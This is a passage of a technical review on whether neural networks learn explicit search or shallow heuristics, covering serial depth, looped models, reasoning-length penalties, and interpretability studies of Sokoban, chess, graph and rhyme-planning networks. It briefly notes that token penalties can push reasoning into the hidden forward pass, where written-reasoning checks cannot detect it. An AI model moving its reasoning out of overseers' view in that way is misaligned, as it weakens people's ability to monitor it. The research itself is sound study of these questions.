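Saving depth requires an enormous increase in width. The transformer checks every possible combination of A, B and C at once, which takes n³ extra positions in its input, where n is the number of junctions. That is about 2 million positions for 128 junctions and 729 million for the maze. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 80 layers are deep enough for 2.1 billion junctions, but the input would need about 10^28 extra positions. For mazes, the ordinary search with one layer per move may be more practical.

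Adding depth also helped much more than adding width in their experiments. They trained transformers to follow sequences of shuffles of five objects and report the arrangement after each shuffle, then recorded how far into a sequence a network kept an accuracy of at least 95%. According to the curves they fitted, a network with 6 layers and a width of 512 kept track for about 23 shuffles. Doubling the width extended this to about 30, and quadrupling the depth extended it to about 310.

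Google DeepMind's *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures a language model's depth as the longest chain of elementary operations between one readable token and the next. Each operation combines two numbers or applies a simple function to one. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the chain has at most 4,490 operations in the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662 in the 27-billion-parameter version. These upper limits overstate the time available for planning, because long sums use up many of the operations. Adding 4,096 numbers, for example, takes 12 operations in a row.

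A network can also grow without getting deeper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed a mixture-of-experts design that has 91 billion parameters but uses only about 11 billion of them for each token. Their software calculated its depth as 4,096, compared with 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The extra parameters can store more facts and heuristics, but they don't add sequential steps for planning.

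### Shortcuts through serial calculations

When a calculation has more steps than a network has layers, training may find a different way to get the same answers. Liu and colleagues studied this with automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. The obvious way to simulate an automaton takes one step per symbol, so a sequence of 100 symbols would need 100 layers.

"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that a transformer can simulate a finite automaton with far fewer layers than there are symbols in the input. It can work out in parallel what each pair of neighbouring symbols does to every possible state, then combine the pairs into fours, the fours into eights, and so on. This takes seven rounds for 100 symbols. Many automata need even fewer layers. One layer can tell whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s by adding them up and checking the total.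 Two layers can track the position of a walker in a corridor who moves left or right unless a wall is in the way, however long the corridor and the walk.

Gradient descent found such shortcuts. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, their best network got more than 99% of the states right on new sequences. It couldn't have memorized the answers, because it trained on at most a million sequences, a negligible fraction of those possible. But training was unstable, and these results come from the best of 20 runs. The odd-or-even task was also easier than the earlier lamp example with 100 switches, because every symbol mattered and training supplied the correct state after each one.

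The shortcuts were less robust than step-by-step calculation. On the odd-or-even task, half the symbols in training were 1s, and accuracy fell when that proportion changed. The transformers seemed to count the 1s and then fail on totals they had rarely seen. They also did much worse on longer sequences. A recurrent network, which updates its state after each symbol, made no errors in either test. Transformers matched it when Liu and colleagues trained them to output each intermediate state and to attend mainly to recent ones.

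A shallow network can give the right answers without going through every step, and may then fail in unfamiliar conditions, much as a set of heuristics would. But the same shortcuts could also help a network search, because predicting where a series of moves leads means simulating an automaton. If a network can predict the end of a 20-move plan in a few layers, and can check many plans in parallel, it can do more search in its limited depth than the number of moves suggests.

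### Language models as collections of shallow circuits

A forum post from March 2026 applies similar reasoning to language models as a whole. Its author would have predicted in 2019 that systems as capable as today's would be ruthless optimizers, but thinks current models mostly aren't. The post suggests this is because a language model resembles a huge lookup table of small circuits instead of answers. Each circuit is shallow because it has to fit into one forward pass. The circuits share weights, so a network can hold more of them than its width would suggest, and each produces output that others can use.

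Selecting a circuit has to be quick too, so it relies on features of the problem that the network can detect in parallel. As evidence, the author observes that language models often try one strategy after another, and less often use the details of a failed attempt to devise a new strategy. If this account is right, safety training could in principle find the harmful circuits and weaken them one at a time. The author guesses that a network with a trillion parameters contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits, but calls the guess extremely speculative.

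Some of the discussion under the post was about how much information passes from one step to the next. A single token carries only about ten bits, which would severely limit a planner if tokens were the only channel. Commenters pointed out that attention carries much more, since later positions can read the network's internal results at all earlier ones. This largely answers the concern about information, but the network's running time is still limited. Attention only moves information up through the layers, so a chain of dependent steps ends at the top layer. To continue the chain, the network has to write a token, which goes back to the first layer and starts another full pass.

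Commenters also pointed out that writing out reasoning gives a model more serial steps, and that crude mechanisms can combine to produce sophisticated thought, as they seem to in people. One noted that a single logic gate is a shallow circuit and enough gates can make up any program. Checking each circuit for safety therefore may not reveal what a long sequence of them will do. The post concedes that long reasoning complicates its picture but doesn't work out how much. It also reports no experiment that could distinguish a table of circuits from a network that runs a shallow search, so it is best read as a hypothesis about single forward passes.

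### Networks that loop

Developers can give a network more serial time without adding parameters by making it reuse its layers. *One Model to Loop Them All* (2026) describes the usual design, in which one block of layers reads the input, a second runs k times on its own output, and a third produces the answer. Users can change k after training. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) converts an existing language model with 1 billion parameters to this design and continues training it, choosing the number of loops at random for each step. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that looped transformers can match much deeper ordinary ones on reasoning tasks.

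The Tiny Recursive Model, introduced in *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), reuses its weights especially heavily. It has a single two-layer network, which keeps a proposed answer and a set of working notes. The network updates the notes six times and then the answer once, and it repeats this cycle three times. The two layers are therefore used 21 times, for an effective depth of 42. The model repeats the whole process up to 16 times, for a total depth of up to 672 layers.

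One of the tests, Maze-Hard, uses mazes of 30 by 30 cells whose shortest solutions are more than 110 steps long. The network trained on 1,000 of these mazes and was tested on 1,000 others. The table compares the network with the earlier Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which loops through two larger networks, and with a network that predicts the solution directly.

| Network | Parameters | Hard Sudokus solved | Hard mazes solved |
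|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct prediction | 27 million | 0% | 0% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% |
| Tiny Recursive Model with attention | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% |
| Tiny Recursive Model without attention | 5 million (Sudoku), 19 million (mazes) | 87.4% | 0% |

Repetition was more useful than extra layers. When Jolicoeur-Martineau used four layers and fewer repetitions, keeping the effective depth about the same, the number of parameters doubled but accuracy on Sudoku fell from 87.4% to 79.5%. She suspects that the larger network overfitted its small training set, but says she has no theory to explain the result. The result fits the idea that reusing weights pushes a network towards a short general method. Looping isn't sufficient, however, since the version without attention scored zero on mazes (last row) despite having more parameters.

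Looping is only one factor in this comparison. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) notes that the results also depend on heavy use of altered copies of the training examples, on training the network to improve its answer at every stage, and on combining many answers at test time. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the Tiny Recursive Model scored 45% on the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 8% on the harder second version. Later analyses cited in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) found that most of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's success on these puzzles came from its outer loop, which repeatedly refines the answer, and that a plain looped transformer also does well.

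Success at mazes doesn't show that these networks compare routes. A loop that improves one proposed answer could be spreading marks through the maze, as breadth-first search does, or applying some other rule that works by repetition. Each repetition also adds computation in training, and Jolicoeur-Martineau ran out of memory at some of the higher settings. Accuracy on Sudoku was slightly lower at effective depths of 72 and 84 than at 42.

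Some networks that appear to loop gain little serial depth from doing so. Mamba and DeltaNet models usually update a hidden state one token at a time. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) explains that a parallel calculation can produce the same results, so these models are only moderately deeper than transformers. Diffusion language models, which revise many tokens at once over several rounds, are harder to classify. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the hidden serial depth of one such model at up to 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people can't interpret its intermediate drafts, but only 1.1 times if they can.

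### Written reasoning as a loop

Ordinary language models can repeat a computation by writing out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought. Each token they write becomes part of the input to the next pass through the same layers, so the million-parameter search step can run twelve or twelve thousand times with a single set of weights.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T intermediate tokens can compute anything a circuit with T gates can. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reviews results showing that a transformer that writes only about log n tokens for an input of length n can compute no more than constant-depth circuits can. With a polynomial number of tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary programs solve in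 polynomial time, which is more than enough for breadth-first search.

A looped network can do more with each repetition than a model that writes out its reasoning can do with each step, because a repetition updates every position while a written step adds a single token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that looped transformers can carry out any deterministic written reasoning in the same number of steps, and can do more when the number of steps is logarithmic. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) notes that results of this kind describe what suitable weights could compute and don't show that training will find them.

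### Charging for reasoning

Written reasoning also makes running time variable. A model can stop after 500 tokens or continue for 15,000, and its developers can reward it for stopping early. This reward penalizes longer running time, whereas a single pass only has a fixed limit.

In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared several such length penalties. They further trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, which already reasoned at length, on 40,000 competition mathematics problems. In most of their experiments, a correct answer earned 1 point and an incorrect one lost half a point.

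The simplest method cut off any response that exceeded a limit and treated it as wrong. Another gave an extra half point to correct answers shorter than a target length. A third adjusted this target during training to allow longer responses to harder problems. The table gives results on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest, and averages over four problem sets that include it.

| Further training | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
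|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 28.9% | 15,956 | 56.9% | 10,177 |
| Cut-off at 8,192 tokens | 24.8% | 4,465 | 55.3% | 2,915 |
| Cut-off at 4,096 tokens | 19.2% | 2,481 | 49.4% | 1,646 |
| Bonus below 4,096 tokens | 31.0% | 5,915 | 58.7% | 3,636 |
| Bonus with adjustable target | 34.2% | 5,750 | 60.3% | 3,520 |

A strict cut-off was most harmful on the hardest problems. More than 75% of the original model's responses to AIME problems exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on an easier set. The bonuses shortened responses without lowering accuracy. The accuracy gain doesn't show that shorter reasoning is better, because the original model did not receive the further training.

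These charges can be compared with the speed priors. The training objective that Liu and colleagues describe is the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. The policy that maximizes this objective gives each response a weight proportional to

(its probability under the starting model) × e^(reward/β).

If β is 0.1 and a response loses 0.07 points for every 1,000 tokens, each additional 1,000 tokens roughly halves its weight. This matches the linear penalty of one bit per 1,000 steps in the maze example. However, the weighting applies to individual responses, not to programs.

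The reward for accuracy works in the opposite direction. A correct answer earns 1.5 points more than a wrong one, so in this example it can be about 21,000 tokens longer and still have as much weight. A penalty of this size removes only the reasoning that doesn't affect the answer. *REA-RL* (2025) reports this pattern when short responses are rewarded. Signs of reflection fell sharply on easy problems, but models continued to reflect on hard ones, where it helped them reach the right answer.

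To see what the shorter reasoning left out, Liu and colleagues used another language model to label the kinds of reasoning in responses to AIME problems, for a version of the adjustable bonus that was more lenient towards long wrong answers. Backtracking, in which a model abandons an approach and returns to an earlier point, fell from over 30% of the labelled behaviours to just above 10%. The shares for enumerating possibilities and checking results stayed stable, and the share for setting subgoals rose slightly.

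A behaviour that keeps a stable share of a much shorter response still occurs less often. In that version, responses to AIME problems became about a third as long. If the number of labelled behaviours fell in proportion, the model enumerated possibilities about a third as often per problem and backtracked about a ninth as often. The labels also cover only what the model wrote. A penalty on tokens creates an incentive to move work into the forward pass, where it isn't penalised, and counting written behaviours can't detect this.

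The size and form of the length penalty matter in other experiments too. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trained the same kind of model with the same rewards for correct answers and good individual steps, but with different length penalties. Without a penalty, the model solved 32.5% of AIME 2024 problems using an average of 8,027 tokens. A fixed penalty on each step cut this to 3,264 tokens but lowered accuracy to 25.2%. An adaptive penalty used 4,915 tokens and reached 34.0%. Comparing these versions is more informative than comparing them with the original model. It indicates that about two-fifths of the reasoning was unnecessary, but that removing much more reduced accuracy.

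Some developers penalize exploration itself. The method in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) subtracts reward for words that signal reflection, with an adjustment for the difficulty of the problem. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) instead encourages exploration. When a model gives a wrong answer, it loses reward if its response was shorter than a target set above its usual length. Training for language models therefore has no single built-in speed prior, because developers choose whether to penalize, ignore or encourage extra running time.

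A time penalty can also teach a policy to search better. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) used reinforcement learning with a very small penalty on length to train a policy on a simplified path-finding task. The policy had to find a target in one of several branches, and after a wrong choice it had to go back and try another. It learned to back out of wrong branches efficiently, and its average time to reach the target settled at 4WK steps for W branches of length K, or 144 steps for six branches of length six. No heuristic could identify the right branch in advance, so searching was still the quickest way to reach the target.

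## Do trained networks search where the two priors say they should?

A simplicity prior predicts search when tasks vary so much that a planner is shorter than the rules or stored answers it would replace. If training heavily penalizes every step of computation, heuristics should dominate wherever good ones exist, and extra time should make little difference to a network that has learned to do without it. A simplicity prior with a time limit also predicts search on varied tasks if the search fits into the available steps, and heuristics and shortcuts if it doesn't. Under this prior, networks that reuse their weights from step to step should search more than networks that need separate parameters for each step.

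Success at a task rarely shows which of these has happened, so researchers look inside the network. They often start with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some fact, such as the agent's next turn, from the network's internal activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that fact. To find out whether the network uses it, they alter the activations and check whether the behaviour changes to match. Even a matching change doesn't establish explicit search, because a network could form a single plan and follow it without comparing it with others.

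### Extra thinking time in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid and cannot pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network on 900,000 of these puzzles by reinforcement learning, without building in a planner or a world model. The network has three layers and runs them three times before each move. It solved 99% of new puzzles, compared with 96% for a deep network without recurrence.

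Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, arguing that a planner should handle new situations, learn from little data and make good use of extra time. When they made the trained agent wait for up to ten steps before its first move, it solved about 5% more medium-difficulty puzzles. That is hard to reconcile with a strong penalty on computation time, under which the network should have learned to finish computing early. But a heuristic that improves an answer a little each time it runs would also benefit from waiting.

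Guez and colleagues also varied the number of training puzzles. With 10,000, the network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new puzzles than on the training puzzles. For a smaller network with one layer, run once per move, the gap was 33.5 points. With only 1,000 training puzzles, the networks solved a smaller share even of those 1,000. Neither prior explains this, since a table of 1,000 solutions is both shorter and easier to search than a table of 900,000. Guez and colleagues suggest that a large set contains enough easy puzzles to lead the agent gradually to harder ones. Diversity can therefore help training find a good policy, regardless of which policy is shortest.

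Two groups later looked for plans inside networks of this kind. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these directions formed routes from boxes to targets, and the routes became more accurate while the agent waited. They then built puzzles with a short and a long route and altered the activations to favour the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent pushed the box along the long route in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% with random probes.

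Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, also found a plan that guides the agent's moves, and they could predict more than 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. But they would call this search only if the network also compared several plans. They found no sign that the network assigned values to competing plans, and the waiting time a puzzle needed didn't track the number of positions A* would examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search.

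A later study from the same organization, FAR.AI, points the other way. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) traces how the network's weights build a plan. Some weights extend routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, one or a few squares at a time. When a route hits a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can grow. If two routes remain for the same box, they suppress each other until only the stronger stays active. When the researchers cut the connections behind this suppression in one puzzle, both routes stayed active.

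This is good evidence of explicit search in the narrow sense. The network generates several partial routes, discards those that fail and selects one of the rest. Its evaluation is crude, though, because the activations don't record a route's length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that one connects first, much as breadth-first search finds a shortest path without adding up distances. The 2025 study calls the network a mesa-optimizer and presents it as an answer to whether such systems exist.

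The same weights extend a route from any square and at every repetition, as we would expect from the time-limited prior. The evidence on whether repetition is necessary supports that prior less well. Guez and colleagues compared networks that all apply nine layers before each move. A network with one layer run nine times did worse than one with three layers run three times. A network with nine separate layers run once learned slowly at first but ended up about as good as the three-layer network, and it did better when training used harder puzzles (94% against 91.5%).

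Bush and colleagues gave each of two of these networks five waiting steps, or 45 extra layer applications. The network with one repeated layer solved another 0.8% of medium puzzles, and the network with nine separate layers another 5.3%. This is the opposite of what one would expect if weight reuse were the main requirement for learned planning. But the nine-layer network also has about nine times as many recurrent parameters, and both networks reuse their weights from one move to the next. Bush and colleagues also report preliminary evidence of plans in a 24-block network with no recurrence. Its box routes became more accurate up to about the tenth block.

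Sokoban also explicitly penalizes time. In the 2024 study, the agent lost 0.1 points for every step and earned 10 for finishing the puzzle. Yet the trained agent sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box. Forcing it to wait for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circling, which suggests that the agent circles to gain computing time. When Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the agent with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty, standing still replaced much of the walking.

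Six steps lose the agent 0.6 points, so counting only the reward for finishing, they are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of success by more than six percentage points. Six forced waiting steps raised the success rate by 4.7% on average. Circling at the start of every puzzle would therefore lose points, but circling only on the puzzles where it helps most could gain them. The agent does seem to circle selectively, since the plans that the probes read at the start of a circle were 51% accurate, compared with 68% at matched moments elsewhere. A linear step penalty of this size limited the agent's planning but did not replace it with heuristics.

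### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela's chess network has 15 separate layers and no loop, so it is a test of whether look-ahead can develop without repeated layers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without its usual tree search. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network didn't, because simple heuristics were less likely to solve them.

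The best line of play in each puzzle consists of the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's second move. The researchers changed the board slightly, ran the network on the altered board, and copied the activations for one square into a run on the original board. In the tenth layer, copying the activations for the square where the player's second move lands reduced the network's preference for the correct first move by enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square had less than a third of this effect, measured in log odds. A probe could also identify the square where the second move lands with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

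The network therefore uses information about a future move to choose its current one. Jenner and colleagues say they didn't test whether it compares different lines, which they would call search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined this question using 609 puzzles that have an alternative line. Disturbing the squares in one line often made the network choose the other. This suggests that it had computed something about both, although it might have switched to its second choice for some simpler reason.

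Cruz found signs of look-ahead up to the seventh move, counting both players' moves, but the signal for that move was weak. One component in layer 12 carries information back from the third, fifth and seventh moves, so the network reuses part of its look-ahead for different distances even though it has no loop. Other components matter only for particular kinds of position, such as those close to checkmate. The network seems to combine a shared mechanism with specialized ones rather than use one general planner.

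A late-2026 revision of *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* shows how these parts can conflict. The researchers read off the move Leela's network would choose after each layer and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output didn't. They repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles and found that the look-ahead worked much as usual. In 87% of the puzzles the winning line involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the correct move with a quiet one. When the researchers altered the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

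The training objective doesn't explain these errors. When the researchers ran the tree search that supplies Leela's training targets, it put an average of 93% of its weight on the correct move. The most likely explanation is a preference for safe play that works in ordinary games and overrides the look-ahead in unusual ones. So a network can contain look-ahead and still act on a heuristic, and there may be no single answer to which of the two it "really" uses.

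Leela is also weak evidence about what training favours by default, because its network learned to imitate the results of a tree search. Its training data therefore already contained the consequences of looking ahead. Without those examples, a network trained only on wins and losses would have had to learn that looking ahead helps.

### When transformers learn to search a graph

Graph problems allow tighter control, because researchers can generate as many as they like and choose how far ahead the network must look in each. In an early example cited by Jenner and colleagues, Brinkmann and others trained a small transformer to find paths in trees and could describe the algorithm it had learned. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) used more varied graphs. Each problem has a start, a goal and junctions joined by one-way roads, and the network has to name the next junction on a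 path to the goal.

The researchers trained six-layer transformers on 883 million problems. One network trained on randomly generated graphs, where the goal was usually one or two steps away. It did badly on problems that required looking five steps ahead, even though its training had included some. Another trained on graphs designed so that simple rules would fail and every distance was equally common. It was almost always right, both on graphs of this kind and on other kinds.

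Both networks were trained on an enormous variety of graphs, so the number of different problems cannot explain the contrast. Their training problems differed in how often a short-sighted rule gave the right answer. The argument that diverse training tasks lead to search should therefore be narrowed to tasks that vary in ways that make the available heuristics fail.

The researchers traced which operations affected the answer and found that the successful network keeps, for each junction, a set of junctions reachable from it. Each layer merges these sets, so the distance covered can double with every layer, as in the construction by Merrill and Sabharwal. The network then picks a next junction from which it can reach the goal. This counts as explicit search in the narrow sense, since the network explores many partial paths and uses the result to choose a road.

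Doubling the lookahead distance with each search step also weakens the case that search needs loops. Looking 32 steps ahead then takes only five or six copies of the search step, which a network can fit in separate layers.

A network trained on distances of up to 12 also handled 13 and 14, but nothing longer. Larger graphs made the task harder to learn, and adding parameters didn't help. Writing out intermediate steps reduced the number of layers needed, but larger graphs were still harder to learn. The paper concludes that future transformers won't learn to search robustly through standard training, which goes well beyond its experiments on small networks trained from scratch on a single task.

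Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, come closest to testing the time-limited prior directly. Their task is to decide whether two junctions in a graph are connected. They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can do this whenever the shortest path between every connected pair of junctions has at most 3^L steps, which is 9 for two layers and 27 for three. They then analyse what training does with graphs on either side of this limit.

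Graphs within the limit push the network towards the correct algorithm, while those beyond it push it towards a heuristic based on how many connections each node has. The outcome depends on which kind makes up most of the training set. When the researchers removed the graphs that were too large, standard transformers also learned the correct algorithm.

This matches the prediction that search appears where it fits into the available steps. In this analysis, however, too many examples that the network can't solve can also prevent it from learning the algorithm that would have worked on the rest. The prior doesn't predict this, since it would still allow a network to use the exact algorithm on small graphs and guess on large ones.

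However, a network that correctly judges whether two nodes are connected may not be searching. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on grids but poor generalization on graphs made of separate chains. The authors think a network can place a grid's nodes in a simple space where their positions show whether a path exists. It could then answer by comparing coordinates, without exploring any paths.

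### Many narrow rules

Other networks seem to have learned collections of rules where a short general algorithm exists. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* cites a study by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that networks can do arithmetic with a set of heuristics instead of a general method. Column addition takes only a few lines of code, so a strict preference for short programs should favour it over many special rules.

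Arithmetic doesn't require search, since adding two numbers involves no choice among plans. But the compression argument depends on training finding short general programs, and in this case it apparently didn't. We can't tell why from this finding. The rules may have been faster, they may have been easier for gradient descent to build one at a time, or the general method may have been long when written in the network's weights.

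Jenner and colleagues cite work showing that networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello learn to track the position of the pieces without being shown the board. A network needs that information to tell which moves are legal, but it doesn't need to look ahead. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's pieces, and there are at most eight directions to check from each square. A few hundred narrow rules, one for each square and direction, could check all the moves in parallel. Finding this kind of world model in a network is therefore not evidence about whether the network plans.

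Jenner and colleagues also mention evidence that networks of the kind used in transformers tend to add up the results of many shallow circuits. This structure suits both the parallel graph search and narrow rules.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Planning would be more surprising in a language model than in a Sokoban agent, because language models learn mostly from text, with no reward for reaching a goal. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with that word. Researchers have since tried to repeat this result on models with public weights.

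*What's the plan?* (2026) distinguishes two parts of such planning. In forward planning, the model already represents the rhyme when it reaches the end of the first line. In backward planning, the words in the middle of the second line prepare for the rhyme. The study measures both in 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters and reports evidence of implicit planning across this range.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) points out that a probe may find a future rhyme at a position that has no influence on the rhyme the model writes. As evidence of planning, it therefore requires that replacing the activations at that position redirects the output. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) ran this kind of test on small open models and 8,640 generated lines. Changing the activations at the line break never redirected the rhyme, but the same change redirected it at the point where the model produced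 the rhyming word. These models seem to select the rhyme only when they produce it.

Size may explain part of the disagreement. The largest models in that test were far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that intervening on the rhyme in Qwen-3 models with 8 billion to 14 billion parameters changed the final word and some of the words before it. But when the researchers gave those earlier words to an unaltered model, it returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases. The earlier words had evidently done little to set up the new rhyme, so the researchers concluded that these models plan forward but not backward.

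The methods may also miss plans. *Planning or Improvisation?* acknowledges that its tools might not detect every form a plan could take, and notes that the Anthropic study found features for planned words in only about half of its poems. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) located planning for rhymes but not for code or recipes. It attributes this to a lack of clear features for those subjects, not to a lack of planning.

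A model can choose a target word early without searching, by retrieving "night" after "fright" by association, just as a table returns a stored route. It would be searching if it held several possible endings, assessed how well a line could lead to each, and picked one on that basis. Even evidence that several rhymes are active would not show that the model assesses them, because a model that lists likely words always represents more than one.

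Wentworth's wider sense of search fits rhyme planning better. Someone writing a couplet may choose the rhyme first because it is the tightest constraint, then find words that lead to it, just as the shopper in his example first looks for a free hour. Backward planning is the important part on this view, and the Qwen-3 results show little of it. The rhyme studies are evidence that large models can prepare a word in advance within a few passes, but so far they provide little evidence about whether training favours explicit search.

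### A test that would separate the priors

Comparing these studies cannot show which prior is right, because they differ in too many ways. The Sokoban agent has a loop and learned from rewards, while Leela's network has no loop and learned from a tree search. The graph networks learned from correct answers to one narrow problem, and the language models learned from text. Researchers also tend to look for search where they expect to find it, for example by selecting difficult chess puzzles.

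A better test would use one family of tasks and vary the relevant factors separately. Mazes are suitable. The network would take the map as input and output the first move of a shortest route. It would have one position for each cell, and at each step a position would receive information only from neighbouring cells. This rules out the doubling trick, so information can travel at most 12 cells in 12 steps.

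The experiment would vary four things:

- **Task diversity:** 10 fixed mazes, 1,000 fixed mazes, or a new maze every time, all designed so that following walls often gives the wrong move.
- **Parameter count:** three widths for each kind of network.
- **Weight reuse:** 12 separate layers, or one layer run 12 times.
- **Charge per step:** none, small or large, with the network free to answer before the twelfth step.

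This makes 54 combinations, each trained from ten random starting points, for a total of 540 training runs. The table gives the predictions for networks that receive a new maze every time and are trained with no explicit penalty.

| Exit and network | Simplicity alone | Strong time charge | Simplicity with a time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 8 moves, repeated layer | Search | Heuristics | Search |
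| Within 8 moves, separate layers | Search | Heuristics | Less search |
| At least 40 cells away, repeated layer | Search | Heuristics | Heuristics |

The architecture makes search impossible in the last row, so simplicity alone is bound to fail there. A mixture of near and distant exits would be more informative. If networks stop searching for near exits once most of the training exits are too far away, Ye and colleagues' result extends to planning.

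Testing the effect of weight reuse takes two comparisons, because a single one cannot match both parameters and computation. A layer's parameters grow with the square of its width, so 12 separate layers of width 64 have about as many parameters as one layer of width 222. But running the wide layer 12 times takes about 12 times as much computation as running each of the separate layers once. Researchers would therefore compare the separate layers with a repeated layer of width 222, which matches their parameters, and with a repeated layer of width 64, which matches their computation. An effect that appears in both comparisons would be hard to attribute to size.

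Changing the width also tests why training might prefer short policies. If networks search because they have too few parameters to store routes, wider ones should go back to storing routes for the 1,000 fixed mazes. If training favors search because it occupies a larger volume of parameter space, extra width shouldn't bring the stored routes back. The explicit penalty per step at which networks switch from search to heuristics would measure how much accuracy they give up to save a step. If a network prefers heuristics even without a penalty, that would support a built-in speed prior.

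A network could solve new mazes without searching, so each test maze should have two routes to the exit that begin with different moves. Researchers would look for both routes in the activations, suppress the representation of the shorter one and check whether the network takes the longer. They would then lengthen the preferred route one cell at a time. A network that compares routes should switch when the other becomes shorter, while a network with a fixed preference should switch too late or not at all. Researchers could first check that the method distinguishes two networks with hand-set weights, one that runs breadth-first search and one that follows walls.
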